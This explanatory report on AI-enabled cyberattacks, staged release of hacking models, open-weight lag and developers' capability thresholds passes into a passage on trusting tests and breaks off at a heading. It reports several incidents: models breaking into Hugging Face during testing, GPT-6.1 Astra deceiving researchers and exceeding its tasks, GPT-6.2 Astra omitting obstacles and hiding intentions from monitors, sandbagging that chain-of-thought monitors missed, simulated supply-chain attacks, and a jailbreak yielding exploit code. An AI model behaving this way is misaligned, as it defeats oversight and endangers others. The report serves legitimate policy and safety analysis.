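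In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal says the only new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI for the thieves to hijack. He says the other steps needed no AI, and he disputes the idea that an AI system carried out the theft, which headlines about an "AI tool" could suggest.

The thieves may still have used AI of their own, for instance to prepare the interviews. But the case is poor evidence that AI has made attackers more skilled. It better supports the claim that a company can create a new weak point by giving an AI tool access to important systems. The thieves also relied on patience and on deceiving employees, which a test range with no employees cannot test.

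### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic's misuse study covers many more attackers than these incidents do. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

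Such a large rise across hundreds of accounts is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it could reflect changes in which attackers Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed, and they included only accounts on which they had enough detail. Attackers who used open-weight models do not appear in the data. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

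About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is central to AISI's ranges. So until March 2026, few of these attackers were using AI for the work in which AI had made the most striking progress on the ranges. Those who did scored 10.5 points higher on average, and in the second half of the year the accounts shifted slightly towards work inside networks.

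The user's technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The correlation may be low partly because a person's skill is hard to judge from an account's activity, but the result fits RAND's finding that an agent can solve hacking challenges with very little expert help.

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to the group's use of an agent to link the stages of an attack. If they are right, success on a cyber range that requires a whole attack is a better warning of serious misuse than success on separate puzzles.

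### A rise in attacks since September

More recently, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agent software originally meant for authorised security testing.

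The agents were fast, thorough and cheap to run, but they exploited only familiar weaknesses. They were also easy to detect, which is consistent with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. However, the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total number of attacks rising, if criminals use AI for work they used to do themselves. By the beginning of November, discoveries of flaws had surged, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. The effect may be delayed, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

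### What defenders have gained

Defenders have used AI to find and fix flaws on a large scale. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the operating system's core in one month. He also said that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These totals do not show how many of the flaws AI found, or how many an attacker could have exploited.

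The number of patches is also a poor measure of how safe the software's users are. Attackers can learn of a flaw from its published patch, so machines whose owners are slow to install the patch may become less safe. The NCSC warns that looking for flaws can make an organisation's security worse if its staff have no way to rank and fix what they find, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The NCSC considers known flaws and poor access control more pressing than zero-days for most organisations.

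AI can also help defenders detect and respond to attacks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on using AI to secure systems in advance, investigate threats and automate the response to them. Hugging Face's quick analysis of the attackers' log is a real example of using AI to investigate a threat.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This is a strong argument for approving trusted defenders before an emergency, though Hugging Face says it is not an argument against safeguards. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for approving such defenders.

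### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the day AISI released them. It considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. As KBY Technologies reports, the NCSC does not take the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

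The NCSC tells organisations to reassess their risks, since any analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Its advice has three parts, in order of priority:

1. **Systems connected to the internet.** Disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, install patches for the rest within hours instead of days, and monitor it continuously.
2. **Old systems.** Replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that staff cannot scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into it.
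3. **Everything else.** Use stronger login methods, keep tested backups, practise responding to an incident and remove software that its maker no longer supports.

Little of this advice is new, and it would be worth following even if AI progress slows, because all of it would also help against human attackers. Meeting the deadline is the hard part, especially for a small hospital that has to check each update against its medical equipment. Such a hospital could still disconnect some machines from the internet, which takes less ongoing work.

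### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders. Attackers can clearly tell whether an attack worked, which makes attacks, like mathematics problems, suitable for automation. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, because a quiet week may mean that the network is safe or that nobody has noticed the intruder.

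Mistakes are also more harmful for defenders. An attacker whose agent fails can usually try again, but a defender's agent that installs a faulty patch may shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down. Martin's September article reports that the NCSC is nevertheless building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and that the problem of making the agents' actions safe enough is still unsolved.

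Defenders have advantages that may take longer to matter. A developer can examine its own source code before release, and a single fix can protect every customer who installs it. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, attackers will have fewer to exploit. In a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand) expect AI to improve defence "over time" but to transform the threat within months.

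Defenders could plausibly gain the advantage in the long term, but this is far from certain. AI now writes a lot of new software, which may contain new flaws. Better code also does not stop an employee from trusting a fake recruiter, and some machines no longer receive patches from their manufacturers. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not.

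Whether attackers or defenders gain more may therefore differ between organisations. In the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more than organisations that are slow to patch, because the tools are already cheap and the weaknesses already exist. A well-staffed software company could gain more than its attackers much sooner.

### Data that would settle the question

Lists of notable incidents cannot show who is winning, because they leave out failed attacks and most of the successful ones that nobody publicised. Governments would need regular reports from a representative sample of organisations, including those that had no break-ins. For each attack, the reports should record:

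- whether it succeeded, and what it cost the victim;
- whether a patch for the flaw was available, and for how long;
- how much time passed before someone detected the intruder and removed them;
- what evidence there was that either side used AI, and for which steps.

The last item would keep analysts from counting a case like Binance as an attack by AI merely because an AI tool was involved. But investigators often cannot tell whether a person or an agent typed a command, so the total number of successful attacks would be more reliable than the number blamed on AI. If that total rose mainly among organisations that had not installed old patches, the NCSC's advice would address most of the problem. If it rose similarly among organisations that patch within hours, that would mean attackers were overcoming good defences as well.

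Testers could also measure the balance between attack and defence directly by running the same range many times with skilled attackers and a live security team, giving AI to neither side, only one side, or both. If attackers succeeded in 20% of trials without AI and 35% when both sides had it, AI would favour attackers on that network. A fall from 20% to 10% would mean it favoured defenders. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models, on both old and well-maintained networks, would show whether the short-term advantage was moving towards defenders.

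## How long can dangerous abilities be kept from attackers?

Dangerous abilities can probably be kept from attackers for about four to seven months at present. AI companies can give their strongest hacking models to defenders first, but the head start ends once attackers can download a model that is about as good. It may end sooner if someone steals a restricted model or gets around its safeguards.

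### Who gets the restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

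By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. The new participants had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

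Since June, Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams must apply for access to Mythos, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

OpenAI says its Daybreak programme has two levels. Both individuals and organisations can apply for one of them, Daybreak Blue. An individual must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity and use a physical security key, and OpenAI may still turn them down. Approved users get fewer refusals from several models when they look for flaws, analyse malicious software or respond to an attack. They may only work on systems they own or have permission to test.

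At the Blue level, OpenAI's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their ordinary safeguards. Daybreak Red, which is normally open only to organisations, reduces refusals on those models too. It also offers specialised hacking models for authorised break-in tests.

A small hospital is unlikely to qualify for Red or have staff who could use it. Under the scheme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), it could hire an approved security company, such as Accenture or CrowdStrike, to use the models on its behalf. The security company is not allowed to pass on its access. But OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra will block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

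### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. The model's training to refuse harmful requests carries over to the copy, but whoever has the weights can often undo it easily. Once the weights have been released, nobody can recall every copy.

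In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag between closed and open-weight models. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model it matched and counted the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 self-contained tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

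GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the self-contained tasks. On the ranges, it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

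Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. But V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier.

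The July estimate left open whether open-weight developers could reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. An early test was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed together. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

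No model had completed The Last Ones before April, so an open-weight developer needed only about three months to achieve a first success. Matching the closed models' reliability took longer, though reliability matters less to criminals with many targets. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights.

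By December an open-weight model had caught up with a later version of Mythos. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the first range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 did not. These numbers are too small to show which model is better. Each Kimi success cost about $42.

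*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that both models used the same agent software, and that AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as released. A separate estimate from Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), puts the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range.

| Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag | Estimate by |
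|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 on tasks, Opus 4.5 on ranges | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months | Barry |

The lag has been fairly steady since the summer, but the models attackers can download keep improving. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the hardest range, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. Testers had Astra by September, so a lag of four to seven months would make an equivalent open-weight model publicly available between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

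The lag could grow if Chinese developers found it harder to learn from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". If so, withholding a model might also slow its imitators. But Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on the ranges within months, even though Anthropic had restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, so withholding a model does not guarantee a long lead.

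### The export controls of June 2026

In June the US government tried a much blunter restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals it employed in the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was switching both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check users' nationality. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

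The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order withheld something attackers could already get from other models.

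The order was also legally novel. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

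On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

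It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most. According to Anthropic, CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", so the filter was probably not the whole reason. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor.

The order may have made foreign governments less willing to rely on American models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that users in allied countries lost access without warning, and recommend open-weight models as one way for those countries to protect themselves. The order was meant to keep American AI away from people who would misuse it, but it could increase demand for open-weight models, which nobody can control.

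### Is the model the right thing to restrict?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, use the June episode to argue that governments pay too much attention to single models. The argument has four steps:

1. A hacking agent's ability depends on its model, its scaffolding and the test it faces.
2. Testers often give the model credit for the whole system's success.
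3. Restricting one model leaves attackers free to build a capable system around another.
4. Restriction is therefore "necessary but not sufficient", and whoever assembles a system should have a duty to assess what it can do.

Riegler and colleagues' main experiment used a tiny model, with 1.2 billion parameters, that runs on consumer hardware. Combined with components the researchers had made by hand, it found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without those components it confirmed none, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. They also cite a study of an 89-task benchmark in which one model passed between 20% and 80% of the tasks, depending on the scaffolding. In that study, an open-weight model found ten zero-days in a web browser using 192 specialised chips for a week.

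The tiny model's perfect score shows that a good result can come mostly from the scaffolding. It is much weaker evidence that attackers don't need a strong model, because skilled people built that scaffolding. A strong model is dangerous partly because it can replace those people. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy also suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot.

In a second experiment, on how people measure jailbreaks, Riegler and colleagues had small models make 225 attempts to get harmful answers out of Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts as successes, but when one of the researchers read those answers, none contained anything an attacker could use. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61%, and the researcher found usable harmful content in 46%. A government that hears of a successful jailbreak therefore needs to know what the attacker gained.

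Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with other companies. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires, and how easily others could find it. Riegler and colleagues note that a finding scores zero if a public tool can do the same thing under similar conditions. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon finding would have scored at or near zero. Such a scale might have prevented the June shutdown, but governments would need to run the comparison themselves, since Anthropic has a stake in the result.

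An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and agrees with those who say it is too late to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, because open-weight models are already very useful for attacks. That seems right for routine attacks on poorly defended networks, but less convincing for the hardest attacks, where the best closed models are still ahead.

### How long a lag is long enough?

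AISI responds that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose attackers get an equivalent model *L* months after the original's release. A defender gets access *s* months after release and then needs *d* months to find its flaws, fix them and install the fixes. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could use it against this defender for *d* months. With staged release, they can do so for *s* + *d* − *L* months, or not at all if that number is negative. The restriction shortens the defender's exposure by *d* months or *L* − *s* months, whichever is smaller.

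Here are four hypothetical defenders with a lag of five months, about the time from Mythos 5's release to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights:

| Defender | Wait for access (*s*) | Time to fix (*d*) | Exposed if everyone gets the model at once | Exposed with staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | 0 months | 2 months | 2 months | 0 months |
| Water company | 2 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
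| Hospital with old scanners | 2 months | 36 months | 36 months | 33 months |
| Small firm still waiting for approval | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | 3 months |

The small firm is worse off, because attackers get an equivalent model before it does. It could avoid this by using the open-weight model itself, if it has the skill and permission. So a restriction is worthwhile for a defender only if the lag before attackers get an equivalent model is longer than the defender's wait for access. Each extra month of lag then helps until the defender has finished its repairs. A lag of two or three months is enough for a software company that gets the model immediately and can fix its products in that time.

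The first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in early April, at most about seven months before the weights of a comparable model became public. Those that joined in June had about five months. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, so at least one rival was slightly faster than predicted.

Both groups had time to fix many flaws, but Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching them. It also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the best tools, but Glasswing had admitted only about 200 by June. Approving defenders faster and helping them install patches would therefore do as much good as delaying attackers for longer, and governments have more control over these two steps than over the delay.

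The calculation assumes a fixed lag, but the lag depends on the attacker. It ends as soon as they can download an equivalent model, steal the restricted one or jailbreak the public version. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A state with its own AI developers may not need to wait for an open-weight release either.

The calculation also leaves out the harm a restriction does to everyone else. Fable's safeguards block many security requests but leave the rest of the model available, so even a modest lag can justify them. The June order withdrew both models entirely. It also kept Mythos 5 from defenders for at least two weeks, which used up most of any time it gained against attackers. A government that wants to withdraw a whole general-purpose model would need to expect a much longer lag and have a plan for how defenders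 will use it.

If the lag fell to two months, staged release would still help companies that get a model on the first day and patch quickly. But the organisations that joined Glasswing in June, eight weeks after the first partners, would have received Mythos Preview no earlier than attackers got an equivalent model.

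## Can developers be relied on to restrain their own models?

AI developers sometimes hold back their models. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one because of its hacking ability and cancelled another that fell short in safety tests. But the delays lasted weeks, OpenAI itself decided when to end them, and the first came after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### How a capability threshold works

Companies' safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The process has four steps:

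1. OpenAI defines an ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It tests for that ability, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. Certain scores, chosen in advance, suggest that the model may have reached the threshold, and experts can then investigate further.
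3. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
4. If the model has reached the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them while it is still developing the model.

The stricter rule exists because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do serious harm before anyone releases it. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

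- find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them, of every level of severity, without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI doesn't say how many counts as "many", so the decision takes a lot of judgement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into one browser and one operating system in expert-led tests, and the experts supervising it were not allowed to give it ideas. Outside testers at Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of their seven hardest challenges.

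OpenAI chose the stricter rating, though it could have argued that this was not "many" well-protected systems. That suggests it applied the definition in good faith, but the wording is vague enough that it could choose the laxer rating next time.

### What OpenAI delayed

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It announces that it "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
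| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |
| 28 September | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | It publishes the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |

The first pause was a response to the intrusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of projects and the largest planned training run were still on hold.

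The threshold for critical cyber capabilities prompted the second slowdown. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI did this before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold, which is sensible when the tests themselves could be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

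It is hard to tell how much time OpenAI lost, because it had not announced a release date for Astra. The large training run resumed less than six weeks after OpenAI realised its models had attacked Hugging Face, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei would have companies wait between generations of models. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic suggests that holding back one training run may delay dangerous abilities by only a few days if other research continues.

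### What safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from the rest of its network, and encrypted saved copies of Astra. It also required new versions to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them, and then restricted their use for an initial period.

Monitoring was probably the most expensive change. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert OpenAI's staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

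OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to resist jailbreaks. This version refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters that block harmful answers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and a monitor that can stop Astra if it exceeds its instructions. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria.

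OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give approved defenders access later. In one of OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating a flaw, compared with 92% for the version meant for approved defenders.

### Did OpenAI follow its own policy?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, 11 days after it said Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still said it would revise the framework in the future.

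OpenAI could reply that its new controls were the missing standards, and that it did halt all work that fell short of them. This is a reasonable reading of the policy, but it means OpenAI wrote the standard while deciding whether Astra met it, and it had a strong interest in finishing both quickly. An outsider cannot tell whether a company with no commercial interest would have set the same standard.

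### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI cancelled its release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model was due in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, draws on a Wall Street Journal report and writes that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

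The reported problem was the model's behaviour, not a new level of ability. Two equally skilled models fall on the same side of a capability threshold even if only one obeys its instructions, so OpenAI needed a separate standard for alignment. It enforced that standard when it had a product nearly ready.

The decision may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, OpenAI had released two cheaper models the week before, and it had a successor ready about seven weeks later. A company that had just fallen behind a rival would find it much harder to cancel a model.

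The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already sold. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

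In September OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra may have stayed within that limit, but nobody outside the company can check unless OpenAI publishes it.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that it rated High for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level is full automation of AI research. One sign of it would be OpenAI making progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

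Anthropic has a comparable threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR reviewed the report and said in November that it understated how much AI was speeding up progress. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current models.

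Acting on a forecast makes sense in principle because safeguards take time to build. It also let Anthropic accept the threshold without conceding that its existing models had crossed it. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. Whether that met the threshold depends on how it is defined, but the review shows why outside access is useful. METR could challenge the company's account because Anthropic had chosen to share internal data with it.

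Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", each with an earlier alert threshold meant to leave time to prepare. In 2025 the company judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. That judgment is a poor guide to Gemini 4, because models have become so much better at hacking since then. Ratings are also hard to compare between companies, because Google DeepMind's cyber level concerns how much a model would help people carry out serious attacks, while OpenAI's Critical level concerns what the model can do by itself.

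### Reasons to trust the companies, and reasons not to

OpenAI made real sacrifices and published evidence that a company interested only in sales would have withheld. In its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra's success on AISI's test network Zero Energy gives some independent support to OpenAI's rating of the model's danger as Critical. But the cyber safeguards were off during the test, so the result does not support OpenAI's judgement that they were sufficient.

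The thresholds did not prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test before release, when OpenAI's system was weaker. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models responsible, as High, which did not trigger the rule requiring safeguards throughout development. OpenAI also admits that its monitoring did not cover all the training and test runs in which models used tools. It believes its usual safeguards, which were off for the test, would have stopped the attack.

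OpenAI's leadership also has the final say. It appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. A board committee can review those decisions and the board can reverse them, which is a real check, but the board is part of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* complains that "the referee is absent".

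A company can also change its promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause in similar circumstances, but withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals raced ahead. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

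OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must publicly acknowledge doing so, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The exception could soon matter, because an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra may appear in early 2027. Such a model might have hardly any safeguards. OpenAI could then easily remain more protective, and its own assessment of the risk would be the only serious obstacle to relaxing its safeguards.

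### Can the tests be trusted?

Thresholds also depend on models doing their best in tests. To see whether it could detect sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, OpenAI told Astra to fail some questions about dangerous subjects and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the cases, though it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret.

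Nobody has shown that Astra sandbags without being told to. Astra got the highest cybersecurity rating, so sandbagging did not lower that rating. Sandbagging is a greater concern where Astra stayed below a threshold. In September OpenAI rated it below High for AI self-improvement, and a model that concealed its skill at AI research would get the same rating.

A model might also behave better in its developer's tests than elsewhere. In OpenAI's main test for attacks on targets outside the assigned task, Astra made none. But AISI found that it carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of a set of simulations. It created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The attacks didn't affect any real systems.

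Both results could be right, because the situations were different. Together they show that a perfect score on one test is weak evidence about behaviour in general. OpenAI acknowledged this on 9 September, when it amended its safety report to warn that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable. Soon after the launch, Transformer had argued that OpenAI was releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities that its researchers could not confidently control.

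Developers' restraint so far suggests that they will accept short delays, but it is weaker evidence that they will give up a large commercial advantage. OpenAI stopped for weeks and cancelled a model it could soon replace. Neither OpenAI nor any of its main rivals has yet faced a case in which following its own policy meant falling far behind.

### What outsiders would need to see

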